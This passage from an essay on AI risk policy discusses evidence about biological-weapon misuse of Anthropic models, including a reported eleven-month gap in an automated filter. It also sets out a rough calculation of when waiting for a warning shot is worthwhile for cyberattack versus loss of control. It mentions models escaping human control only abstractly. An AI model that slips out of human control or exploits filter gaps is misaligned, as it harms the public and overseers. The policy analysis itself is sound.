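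The public has less evidence about biological weapons. In a reply to a critic that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help people with biology, and had blocked possible attempts to misuse them for weapons. Outsiders can't easily check either statement, because the details could help an attacker. Anthropic's August report disclosed that the company had missed a gap in one of its automated filters for eleven months, and had therefore raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The gap is evidence of weak safeguards, but it doesn't show much about whether a model could guide a novice to a working weapon. A warning shot here might be an outbreak, so waiting for one is much worse than waiting for a software flaw.

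The case for waiting therefore depends on the danger. Suppose *e* and *k* are both 0.9 for cyberattack and both 0.4 for loss of control, and the other inputs keep their original values. The break-even loss of influence is then about 7 per cent for cyberattack and 58 per cent for loss of control. If officials are also half as likely to heed an early warning about loss of control, its figure falls to 29 per cent, still about four times the figure for cyberattack. These inputs are guesses, but the figure for loss of control is probably the higher of the two, because officials have acted faster on evidence of hacking than on evidence that a model might not stay under control.
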